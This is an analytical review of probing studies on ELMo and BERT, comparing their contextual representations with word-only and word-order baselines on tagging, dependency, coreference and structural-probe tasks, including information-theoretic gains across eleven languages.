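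Core roles count as syntactic here because they follow grammar closely. For example, the one who acts is usually the subject. The strength of this link depends on the annotation scheme. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compares three schemes and describes PropBank, which supplies the role labels in the edge-probing data, as the closest of the three to syntax. PropBank uses a few numbered roles for all verbs. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Beneficiary. FrameNet defines roles for each kind of situation, so an act of buying has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

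Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained linear probes on multilingual BERT, using the same English sentences labeled under PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet. Accuracy was 96% for PropBank's 5 labels, 94% for VerbNet's 23 and 92% for FrameNet's 189. They recorded which layers each probe weighted most, separately for the verb and its argument, but didn't probe layer zero on its own.

All three role probes relied mostly on the same layers as a dependency probe for the argument, but only the PropBank probe did so for the verb. For the verb, the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on layers that were also useful for identifying the word itself. This makes sense, because labeling someone a Buyer requires information that the verb is about buying. ELMo's large gain on core roles may therefore come partly from using PropBank, and the words might account for a different share of the score under FrameNet.

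#### Small gains with high and low baselines

Proto-role labelling describes a participant in an event by its properties, such as whether it is aware of the event or changes state. ELMo gains 4.7 points on one dataset and 1.0 on the other. The confidence intervals are about ±1 point, so the smaller gain may not be real.

The word-only scores are 80.1 and 82.1, probably because words such as "Mary" and "pushed" already make many of the properties likely. For example, a person is usually aware of pushing someone, whatever else the sentence contains. The small gain over these scores shows that context adds little to the words on this task, but it doesn't mean that the vectors contain little semantic information.

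The probe also had little training data, with 7,600 examples in one proto-role dataset and 4,900 in the other, compared with about 600,000 for semantic roles. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used a different probe, with a separate regression for each of eleven properties, and concluded that BERT does encode proto-roles. Several of their probes, mostly those for properties typical of subjects, relied on the same layers as the dependency probe, so it is hard to separate semantics from syntax even on this task.

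Winograd coreference also shows a small gain, but its baseline is very low. In sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", the probe has to decide whether "they" refers to the characters or the audiences. Positive and negative examples are equally common. ELMo scores 53.5 and its baseline 54.3, so neither the words nor the context helped much. BERT-large reaches 61.4, with an interval of about ±6 points.

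Ordinary coreference is the clearest problem for the syntax-over-semantics conclusion. Tenney and colleagues name it as their example of a semantic task that gains little, and ELMo's gain of 8.7 points fits that description. They added BERT in a revised version, where BERT-large gains 15.7 points on coreference and 15.2 on dependencies, and BERT-base gains 15.3 and 15.0. The error reduction is still larger on dependencies, at 77% against 65%, but coreference isn't a good example of a small improvement when context removes nearly two-thirds of the errors.

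#### A wider set of tasks

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, tested more kinds of semantic label. They trained linear probes on every layer of six contextual models and compared them with a linear probe on GloVe. When a task involved two words, the probe received both vectors and their elementwise product, which let it measure how closely the two vectors matched.

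The two studies' results agree fairly well where they overlap. On dependency labels from the same collection of web text, ELMo's layer zero scored 78.5% and its best layer 93.0%, compared with edge-probing scores of 80.4 and 93.9.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Its part-of-speech and syntactic dependency results come from newspaper text, and "best layer" excludes layer zero.

| Task | GloVe | ELMo: layer zero | Best layer | BERT-large: layer zero | Best layer |
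|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.5 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Syntactic dependency labels | 77.5 | 82.1 | 96.1 | 83.6 | 96.2 |
| Semantic dependency labels | 71.8 | 77.5 | 93.3 | 81.3 | 93.9 |
| Roles that prepositions mark | 40.8 | 41.5 | 75.4 | 38.4 | 79.2 |
| Coreference | 73.0 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 81.1 |

Semantic dependency labels describe relations of meaning rather than grammar. BERT-large gains 12.6 points over its own layer zero on both semantic and syntactic dependency labels. ELMo gains 15.8 points on semantic labels and 14.1 on syntactic ones. Error reduction is larger for syntactic labels; for ELMo, it is 78%, compared with 70% for semantic labels. The two tasks are related, however, because many semantic relations follow from the grammar.

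Context helps more with labeling the meaning of prepositions than with any other task in the table. In "I was booked for 2 nights at this hotel in Oct 2007", "for" marks a duration, "at" a place and "in" a time. The same prepositions can mark other relations in other sentences, so a word-only probe gets about 40% right, while a probe on BERT-large gets 79.2%.

These results suggest that the size of a gain depends mainly on how often the words alone don't determine the label, and on whether the encoder can supply the missing information. Whether the task is syntactic or semantic matters less. Tenney and colleagues' conclusion fits most of their ELMo results but doesn't hold for contextual vectors in general.

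Coreference shows that one layer can have a negative gain with one probe even when ELMo encodes useful information from the sentence. ELMo's two contextual layers score 71.3% and 68.5%, below both GloVe and ELMo's own layer zero. One likely reason is that matching words is a good clue to coreference, since two mentions of "Obama" usually refer to the same person, and the contextual layers make the words harder to match. When Liu and colleagues gave the probe a mixture of all the layers, the score rose to 73.2%. With the edge probe, which also received a mixture but had two layers of its own, ELMo showed a clear gain on the same task.

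### How much of the gain comes from nearby words

A gain over a lexical baseline shows that information from the rest of the sentence helped, but that information could be very simple. Tenney and colleagues tested this by giving the baseline small amounts of extra information and measuring how much closer its score came to the full encoder's.

In relation classification, the task is to name the relation between two spans of a sentence. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the spans are "burst" and "pressure" and the relation is cause and effect. The word "caused" indicates the relation, but the lexical baseline doesn't receive it because it lies outside both spans. Giving the baseline a bag of words, meaning the words of the sentence without their order, recovered more than 70% of ELMo's 22-point gain. Most of that gain therefore came from the presence of keywords rather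 than from semantic reasoning.

The same addition recovered 20% to 50% of the gain on entity types, depending on the encoder, and much less on the other tasks. Knowing which words are in a sentence doesn't usually help label a dependency between two of them.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, has a baseline that includes the whole text. A classifier that used weighted word counts got 54.6% of the labels right, and a probe on a language model's token embeddings got 54.5%, where chance was 10%. A probe on layer 11 got 63.6%. This 9-point gain is smaller than ELMo's on relations, but keywords can't explain it as easily, because both word-based classifiers had access to them.

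To capture local word order, Tenney and colleagues added a convolutional layer to the lexical baseline. The layer computes a new vector for each token from the token and a fixed number of neighbours, using weights learned from the labelled examples. Averaged over the tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two.

On constituents, a convolution over two neighbours matched ELMo, so nearby words are enough to produce the full 15-point gain on that task. Local context also accounts for most of the gain on dependencies, parts of speech and core roles. For example, a word after "the" is probably a noun or an adjective, and a noun just before a verb is probably its subject. ELMo's advantage over the convolution was larger on coreference, proto-roles and non-core roles. Its gains on the more semantic tasks are small, but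 a larger share of them comes from more distant context.

Given these figures, a high score on most of these tasks is not evidence that an encoder represents the structure of a whole sentence. The figures don't mean, however, that ELMo itself relies on two neighbours for 79% of what it adds, because ELMo and the convolution could reach the same score in different ways. The convolution learned from the task's labels how to use neighbouring words, while ELMo's layers learned from raw text and stayed frozen.

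A version of ELMo with random weights above layer zero also beat the lexical baseline, so the architecture helps even without training. The learned weights still accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement.

ELMo handles long dependencies better than these simpler alternatives. Tenney and colleagues grouped the dependency examples by the number of words between a word and its head. The scores of the convolutions and the random ELMo fell rapidly as this distance grew. ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower with eight words in between than with none. Local context can't explain this small drop, so it is better evidence that ELMo encodes sentence structure than the average gain of 13.6 points.

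### Layer by layer from layer zero

A comparison between layer zero and the full model leaves open where in the network the gain arises. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained a series of edge probes on BERT. Probe P⁽⁰⁾ received only layer zero, P⁽¹⁾ received a weighted sum of layers zero and 1, and so on up to the top layer L. The contribution of layer ℓ is the improvement that comes from adding it:

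Δ⁽ℓ⁾ = Score(P⁽ℓ⁾) − Score(P⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾)

Added together, the contributions of layers 1 to L equal the full score minus the layer-zero score. The method therefore splits the gain over the lexical baseline into one part for each layer. To summarise where the gain arises, they calculate an "expected layer", the average layer number weighted by these contributions:

Expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ⁽ℓ⁾ / Σ Δ⁽ℓ⁾

If the first layer raises the baseline score from 80 to 86 and the second raises it to 90, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 1.4. Examples that the probe gets right at layer zero don't affect the result. For parts of speech, this excludes the 89% of tags that were already correct at layer zero.

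The expected layers followed the order in which older language-processing systems performed these tasks, with parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. For many tasks, the largest contributions came from layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large's 24. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute these early gains to "heuristic shortcuts", where a probe can guess the answer from shallow statistics. The results for nearby words also indicate that much of the gain over the baseline is easy to obtain.

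Later layers can use the rest of the sentence to correct a wrong label suggested by the word alone. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes for the lower layers label "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, once the role probe identifies "toronto" as the thing that someone smoked, the entity label changes to an organisation, which is correct because "toronto" here is a sports team. The researchers selected such sentences because they were ambiguous, so the examples don't show how often these corrections happen.

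Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the experiment on BERT-base. They confirmed the scores but disputed the explanation that syntax comes before semantics, because tasks also differ in context length. For a pair of spans, context length is the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the second. They found that the expected layer for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations rose as they included longer examples.

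The averages can be misleading. Within every range of context lengths, the expected layer was lower for dependencies than for entity types, but the averages come out in the opposite order if the dependency examples are all long and the entity examples all fairly short. Slobodkin and colleagues found that varying the mix of lengths could put seven tasks in 196 different orders.

They studied where gains arise, not their size, but the same problem probably affects comparisons of size. ELMo's gains of 13.6 points on dependencies and 8.7 on coreference are averages over examples with very different distances. A fairer test of syntax against semantics would compare the two at equal distances and with equal amounts of training data.

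### Finding a link as well as naming it

Edge probes receive the correct spans, which makes the word-only baseline stronger. On entity types, ELMo's baseline scores 92.0 because the probe is given the words that form each name. Liu and colleagues used a different dataset, and their probe also had to find the names. ELMo's layer zero then scored 64.4 and its best layer 82.9, a gain of 18.5 points, compared with 3.5 in edge probing. A word-only probe can't distinguish sentences where a word such as "Bank" is part of a name from sentences where it isn't.

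Separate probes handled the two parts of the dependency problem. One labelled the link between a word and its correct head, as in edge probing. The other received two words and predicted whether they were linked. Half of its examples were real links, and the other half replaced the head with a random word from the same sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

| Syntactic dependencies in newspaper text | GloVe | ELMo: layer zero | Best layer | BERT-large: layer zero | Best layer |
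|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a given link | 77.5 | 82.1 | 96.1 | 83.6 | 96.2 |
| Deciding whether a link exists | 74.1 | 78.3 | 89.0 | 82.2 | 89.6 |

Compared with layer zero, context reduces ELMo's probing errors by 78% when the task is to label a dependency between two words, but by only 50% when the task is to detect one. For BERT-large, the reductions are 77% and 42%. A high score on dependency labeling can therefore hide a weaker ability to identify which words are linked.

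Word-only scores for detecting dependency links are surprisingly high, partly because the wrong heads are chosen at random. "The" often depends on a noun and hardly ever on an adverb, so a probe can reject many false pairs without sentence context. The words alone help much less when a sentence contains several nouns that "the" could depend on, and a parser has to make that kind of choice for almost every word.

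## Finding whole dependency trees: a task that word vectors alone cannot do

An edge probe for dependencies receives two words that the annotation has already linked. A parser has to find the links itself, and a sentence of 20 words has 190 possible pairs but only 19 links. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduces a probe for this harder task. On ELMo's layer zero, the probe does worse than a rule that links every word to the next one, so the word-only baseline, though strong in tagging, is the wrong one to subtract here.

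### How the structural probe works

In "the dog chased a cat", the root of the dependency tree is "chased". "Dog" and "cat" depend on "chased", "the" depends on "dog" and "a" depends on "cat". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "The" is one link from "dog", two from "chased" and four from "a".

The probe consists of a single matrix B, which is the same for every word and sentence. It turns each word's vector h into a new vector Bh, and the squared distance between two of the new vectors is

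d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B until this number is as close as possible to the tree distance d_T for all pairs of words in the training sentences:

min_B Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_i,j | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

Here |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have far more word pairs, from dominating the result.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but left the reason open. One possible reason is geometric. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one step from the verb in the parse tree and two steps from the others. With ordinary distances, two dependents can be two units apart only if they lie on opposite sides of the verb, and three points can't all be opposite each other. With squared distances, each dependent can lie one unit from the verb in its own perpendicular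 direction, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2.

To build a tree for a new sentence, the researchers predict the distance between every pair of words and take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One simple way to find it is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any link between words that are already connected. The tree's links have no labels or directions.

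The usual score is UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, which is the percentage of links in the annotated tree that also appear in the predicted one. For example, a left-to-right chain links each word to the next. In "the dog chased a cat", it scores 75% because three of its four links are correct and one wrongly joins "chased" to "a" instead of "cat".

A second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree. It has its own matrix B, trained so that the squared length of Bh approximates the number of links between the word and the root. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root.

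### Word order as the baseline

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on *Wall Street Journal* sentences, ignoring punctuation in the scores. The table gives percentages.

| Input | Links found (UUAS) | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo layer zero | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Distance-weighted average of layer-zero vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM on top of layer zero | 59.8 | 64.4 |
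| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The chain scores 48.9 because about half of all dependency links in this text join neighbouring words. It uses no vectors and no training.

Layer zero gets 26.8% of the links right, compared with about 10% for a random tree over 20 words, probably because a probe can learn that determiners tend to be close to nouns. But the vectors contain no information about position. In "she gave the dog the bone", both tokens of "the" have the same vector, so the probe can't tell which one belongs to "dog". The formula also puts the two tokens at distance zero, so the minimum spanning tree always links them. This link is wrong, and the same error occurs with almost every repeated word.

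Finding the root is different because it depends on a property of one word. A word-only probe can learn that verbs are usually near the top of the tree and determiners near the bottom. It then picks the word whose type is usually shallowest, which is right 54.3% of the time. It should fail mostly when a sentence has several verbs and the main one isn't the most likely root based on word type alone. The chain does badly, presumably because it makes the first word the root, and English sentences rarely start with their main verb.

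The distance-weighted average gives each word a mixture of all the layer-zero vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve at each step away from the word. Neighbouring words end up with similar vectors, so the probe can recover something like the chain. The probe's score of 51.7 is only 2.8 points above the chain's, and the average doesn't help it find the root.

The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. ELMo's layer 1 finds 50.2 points more links than layer zero but only 28.1 points more than the chain. The other 22.1 points just bring the probe up to the level of a rule that needs no language model. The right baseline for finding links is therefore the chain, which uses word order, rather than layer zero, which uses word identity.

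BERT-large still does well compared with the chain, which finds every link between neighbouring words and no others. Even if BERT-large also finds all of those, its remaining 33.6 points must come from the 51.1% of links that join words further apart, so it finds at least 65% of these longer links.

A baseline that learns from both word order and word identity is stronger than one that uses only one of them. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) trained such a baseline on GloVe vectors and the distance between words. It chose the correct head for 58% of words, compared with 26% for a baseline that always chose the word to the right. A probe that combined GloVe vectors with BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, scored 77%. That is 51 points above the simpler baseline and 19 above the GloVe-and-distance baseline, which is the more demanding comparison.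 These scores are stricter than UUAS because they count the direction of each dependency.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* deals with word identity differently, by subtracting each word's layer-zero vector from its contextual vector before training the probe. The best layer of T5 3B still gave a UUAS above 70%. Subtraction may not fully remove the word's identity, since later layers may encode it differently, but it makes the probe less likely to rely on the original word vector.

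### How the score depends on the probe and on distance

A UUAS of 82.5 does not measure how much syntax BERT's vectors contain, because another probe of the same size can score higher. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared the structural probe to a more traditional parser with an identical set of parameters. The parser's UUAS was 11.1 points higher in English, and it scored higher in seven of nine languages. The structural probe did better on the other common measure, the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. The two methods have different training objectives, and their ranking depends on the measure used.

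Nearby words also remain easier to link when the vectors come from much larger models. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They wrote sentences in which another noun stands between the subject and the verb, such as "the mouse by the cat moves". A variant of the structural probe often linked "moves" to "cat", as a chain would, and it parsed more of these sentences incorrectly than correctly. On ordinary text, however, the probes scored far above a baseline that uses only the distance between words, so they don't just reproduce the chain.

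Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, broke the score down by dependency type for five models. BERT-base had the highest overall UUAS, 81.5, ahead of GPT-J-6B at 78.3, although GPT-J is more than 50 times larger. In every model, accuracy fell steeply as the distance between linked words increased, then levelled off after the first few words. The probes did best on fixed expressions such as "up to" and on passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between two clauses.

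Word identity alone isn't enough to find whole dependency trees, but the task is still easier with some words than with others. Vigneaux and colleagues measured how varied the heads of each relation are, counting words with similar fastText vectors as partly the same. At equal distances, relations with more varied heads had lower scores. Together with the average distance and its spread, this measure accounted for 74% of the variation in scores between relations in BERT-base. A probe that recovered abstract grammatical relations equally well for all words shouldn't show this pattern.

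They also probed a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, and its UUAS peaked at 9.3. They take this as evidence that the results depend on word order. But 9.3 is surprisingly low, about what random trees would score. Missing word order can't be the whole explanation, because ELMo's layer zero also contains no word order and reaches 26.8.

### Labelling a structure and finding it

Probes that use only word vectors are also better at naming phrases than at finding them. When an edge probe receives the correct span and only has to name the type of phrase, the input layers of ELMo and BERT score about 69. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) used a linear probe that also had to find the phrases. For every possible span in the sentence, it predicted either a phrase type or no phrase, and a further step removed overlaps that couldn't belong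 to one tree. The F1 score was 18.1 with GloVe vectors and close to 80 with the best layers of three kinds of language model.

The probe represented each span by the vectors of its first and last words, their product and their difference. With static embeddings, this makes some very different spans identical. In "the cat chased the dog", both the whole sentence and the phrase "the dog" start with "the" and end with "dog". The probe receives the same input for both, so it must make the same prediction, although one is a sentence and the other a noun phrase. With contextual embeddings, the two tokens of "the" can have different vectors, which gives the probe a way to separate the spans.

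The two studies used different vectors, probes and data, so the 51-point difference between 69 and 18.1 doesn't come only from having to find the phrases. But the difference is consistent with the earlier result for entity names, where the word-only score was also much lower when the probe had to find the names itself.

Peters and colleagues also gave the same kinds of vectors to a full parser, which has its own LSTM layers for reading the sentence. With this parser, GloVe scored 91.8, up from 18.1, and the best contextual vectors scored 93.9. The advantage of context shrank from about 60 points to 2.1 because the parser could compute the context itself. Word vectors are therefore nearly as useful as contextual vectors to a system that can combine them in order, even though they cannot produce a tree alone.

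### Whether the probe reads the neighbouring words

If a parser can build good trees from static embeddings and their order, a probe might do something similar with a contextual vector that stores the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, call this the context-only hypothesis. It holds that the probe uses only the identities of the words around each token and learns the grammar from its own training labels.

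They first tested whether the vectors contain those identities. Using English web text, they trained seven probes, each with one hidden layer of 64 units. Each probe received one token's vector and predicted the word at a different position, from three words before the token to three words after it. There were 8,282 possible answers and about 43,000 training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best layer of BERT-base for each position.

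| Word to predict | ELMo layer zero | ELMo layer 1 | BERT-base, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 85.0 | 81.5 | 84.8 |
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

At layer zero, a probe can only guess a neighbour from the word itself, for example that "the" often follows "of". With BERT's layer zero, probes identified the neighbouring word in only 6% to 12% of cases. By layer 3, a probe could name the exact next word in 62.3% of cases. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard these figures as conservative, since a vector that points to "runs" instead of "ran" counts as a failure but would be almost as useful for grammar. They also suggest that BERT may outperform ELMo in syntax probes because it stores the neighbouring words more exactly.

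A gain over layer zero doesn't by itself show that a model encodes syntax. Layer zero contains neither the neighbouring words nor the structure of the sentence, so access to either could explain the gain equally well. An untrained encoder is a fairer comparison because it mixes in the neighbouring words, but Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that it isn't decisive either, since a trained model may just store the same context in a form that is easier to use.

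They also compared probes trained on small sets of examples. BERT's layer zero beat layer 6 at naming dependencies with up to 1,024 training examples, and at deciding whether a link existed with up to 512. If BERT's middle layers already encoded dependencies, a probe should need few examples to find them, and those layers' lead over layer zero should be largest when labels are scarce. The layer-zero probe learned easy cases such as determiners faster, perhaps because the word itself is clearer in those vectors.

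That result doesn't prove that layer 6 lacks structure, because learning speed also depends on properties unrelated to grammar. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined ELMo's layer-zero vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the probe learned faster and beat the layer 1 probe with up to 2,048 examples.

Zhang and Bowman provide the best evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis. They ran a similar test with about 1,000 possible neighbouring words and found that untrained LSTMs preserved the neighbours' identities better than any trained model. But the untrained LSTMs did worse than the language models at part-of-speech tagging and supertagging. If only the exact neighbours mattered, the untrained LSTMs should have done better.

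This evidence does not rule out a looser form of the claim. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) suggests that contextual vectors encode relevant features of the surrounding words more strongly than the words' identities. If a vector encodes that a plural noun comes before the word, a probe could use that grammatical information to guess a subject without any representation of the whole tree. The convolution results from edge probing are consistent with this, since two neighbours on each side were enough to recover most of ELMo's gain.

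To argue that a gain over layer zero comes from a syntax tree, a researcher needs a baseline that also has access to nearby words and their order. The researcher also needs to show that the gain holds for links between distant words, where that baseline should fail.

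## Part-of-speech and dependency probes in eleven languages, measured against fastText

Nearly all the comparisons so far come from English, where a word has few forms and its ending often reveals little about its role in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues ran part-of-speech and dependency probes in eleven languages. They took contextual vectors from multilingual BERT, a single model that Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and used fastText as their main word-only baseline. BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five languages. It won on dependency labels in all eleven, but by at most 12% on the measure they chose. They also argue that a perfectly measured gain would reflect the language rather than the model, which would make gains over a baseline much less useful than other probing studies assume.

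### Measuring the gain in bits

The study measures uncertainty instead of accuracy. Let T be the label of a token, such as "noun". The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label before the probe receives any vector:

H(T) = −Σ_t p(t) · log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of tokens with label t. Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The 16 English tags are not equally common, so their entropy is lower, at 3.61 bits.

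Let R be the contextual vector of the token. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once R is known. The word-only vector for the same token is c(R), where c is a function that removes the context from R: it works out which word R belongs to and looks up that word's fixed vector. The gain G is the difference between the two remaining uncertainties:

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

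The true probabilities in these formulas are unknown, so the researchers estimate each term with a probe. The probe assigns a probability to every possible label, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct label. A correct label with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits. Cross-entropy therefore depends on the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. In Indonesian, for example, the BERT and fastText probes both got 92% of tags right, but BERT's cross-entropy was slightly worse.

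### Why the true gain cannot be negative and an estimate can

The proof assumes that BERT never gives two tokens in different sentences or positions exactly the same vector. If so, R determines the word, and therefore also c(R). Knowing both R and c(R) is then the same as knowing R alone:

H(T | R) = H(T | R, c(R)) ≤ H(T | c(R))

The inequality holds because extra information can't increase the average uncertainty under the true probabilities, so G is never below zero. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no computation on a variable can add information to it.

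A probe's cross-entropy is the true remaining uncertainty plus an error term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The error term is never negative. With one probe for each kind of vector, the estimate is

Estimated gain = G + KL(word-only probe) − KL(contextual probe)

Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the uncertainty it estimates, but the difference between them can be above or below the true gain G. The estimated gain is too high when the word-only probe has the larger error, and negative when the contextual probe's error exceeds the word-only probe's by more than G.

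Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because the lowest cross-entropy gives the most accurate estimate. This goes against the usual advice to keep probes simple. For each language, task and kind of vector, they trained 50 neural probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used its cross-entropy on separate test data as the estimate. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.

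### Results for part of speech and dependency labels

The table gives the bits of uncertainty that remain with each kind of vector, so lower is better. The languages are ordered by BERT's gain over fastText on part of speech.

| Language | Tagged training words (thousands) | Part of speech: one-hot | fastText | BERT | Dependencies: one-hot | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 296 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
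| English | 204 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Marathi | 3 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 2.26 | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| Urdu | 109 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Czech | 1,173 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Telugu | 5 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.85 | 1.31 | 1.09 |
| Indonesian | 97 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.77 |
| Basque | 73 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
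| Finnish | 163 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Tamil | 6 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 2.44 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Turkish | 38 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

On part of speech, BERT clearly outperforms fastText in Korean and English and clearly underperforms it in Turkish and Tamil. Some of the other results are fragile. The Marathi test set has only 412 words, so BERT's accuracy lead of 83% to 79% there comes from about 16 words.

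Besides using context, multilingual BERT shares its vocabulary and weights among 104 languages, whereas each fastText baseline specialises in one. The study doesn't include BERT's own layer zero, which would have been a stricter baseline. A negative gain over fastText therefore doesn't show that BERT's contextual layers made its word vectors worse.

#### What the 12% is a share of

The largest gain over fastText on dependency labels is 0.55 bits, in English. Pimentel and colleagues divide this by the total entropy of the labels, 4.48 bits, to get 12%. FastText had already removed 3.48 of those bits, so even a vector that determined every label perfectly would have gained only 22%.

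BERT's gain is 55% of the 1.00 bit that fastText left unexplained. The English gain on part of speech, 0.16 bits, is 4.4% of the total entropy but about 41% of what fastText left. Accuracy on English dependency labels similarly rises from 78% with fastText to 91% with BERT, which removes 59% of the errors. The study's conclusion that BERT encodes at most 12% more information than a simple baseline is correct, but it makes a large improvement sound negligible.

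In some of the other languages, BERT's gain is still small when measured as a share of the remaining uncertainty. On dependency labels, BERT removes 47% of that uncertainty in Korean, but 14% in Finnish, 5% in Tamil and 4% in Turkish.

A shortage of labelled examples can't fully explain these differences, since Czech has more than five times as many labelled dependencies as English, yet BERT gains only 0.17 bits there. Grammar probably matters too. English "love" has the same form as a subject and as an object, but Czech uses "láska" for the subject and "lásku" for the object, so the word-only probe gets this information from the word itself.

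### What spelling adds in languages with rich endings

In Turkish, a single word can express what takes a phrase in English. "Evlerimizde" means "in our houses" and consists of "ev" (house) followed by endings for the plural, "our" and "in". Most nouns have many such forms, and a corpus of 38,000 words contains only a small fraction of them.

Unseen word forms are a serious problem for one-hot vectors, which contain no information about them. With fastText, the probe can still use the spelling. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which adds a vector for the whole word to vectors for its fragments of three to six letters. Markers at the beginning and end of the word distinguish a suffix from the same letters elsewhere. For an unseen word, the sum of the fragment vectors still provides a useful vector.

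Using fastText instead of one-hot vectors reduces uncertainty about part of speech by 74% in Turkish, 76% in Finnish and 70% in Tamil, compared with 39% in English and 24% in Urdu. In Turkish, accuracy rises from 79% with one-hot vectors to 95% with fastText, which is higher than BERT's 92%.

Not all of fastText's advantage comes from spelling, since fastText also learns from how words are used in raw text. Bojanowski and colleagues isolated the effect of spelling by comparing fastText with skip-gram, which is nearly the same method without the word fragments. The fragments raised accuracy at completing grammatical analogies, such as "cat, cats; dog, ...", from 52.8% to 77.8% in Czech, but only from 70.1% to 74.9% in English. So spelling probably accounts for much of fastText's advantage in languages with many word endings.

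The amount of tagged text matters too. Czech words also have many forms, but the one-hot probe, trained on over a million words, left only 0.35 bits, the lowest one-hot figure among the eleven languages.

BERT has access to spelling as well, through its word pieces, but in a less convenient form. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 probing tasks in 42 languages for *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*. The words they probed, which often had informative endings, were split into 3.1 pieces on average. Hiding the probed word hurt the probes more than hiding other parts of the input, even though the data included forms that are ambiguous without context.

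*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) used a different method and also found that fastText did better in Turkish, where it beat multilingual BERT on part of speech, tense, number and case. Immer and colleagues attribute this to the way Turkish builds words by adding endings. On dependency labels, BERT was better in all six of their languages. They scored each kind of vector by how probable it made the correct labels, averaged over all the settings a probe might have. This score penalises probes that are more complex than the task requires. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so memorising words did not help.

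### Whether the gain describes the language or the model

If every contextual vector is unique, R determines more than the word. It also determines the whole sentence S and the token's position in it. A perfect probe could recover the sentence from R and then work out the label, so R contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Writing W for the word and I for information, the true gain becomes

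G = I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W)

The true gain is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about the label once the word is known. Because the formula doesn't include BERT, a large true gain would mean that the label is ambiguous without context, whichever model supplied the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would provide insight into language and not into the vectors.

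#### Whether the vectors are unique

The argument depends on the uniqueness assumption, which they support only informally. There are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact match is extremely unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of the assumption for causal transformers. With probability one over the random initial weights, two different texts produce different vectors at their last token, both before and after training. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in several models and found no pair with identical vectors.

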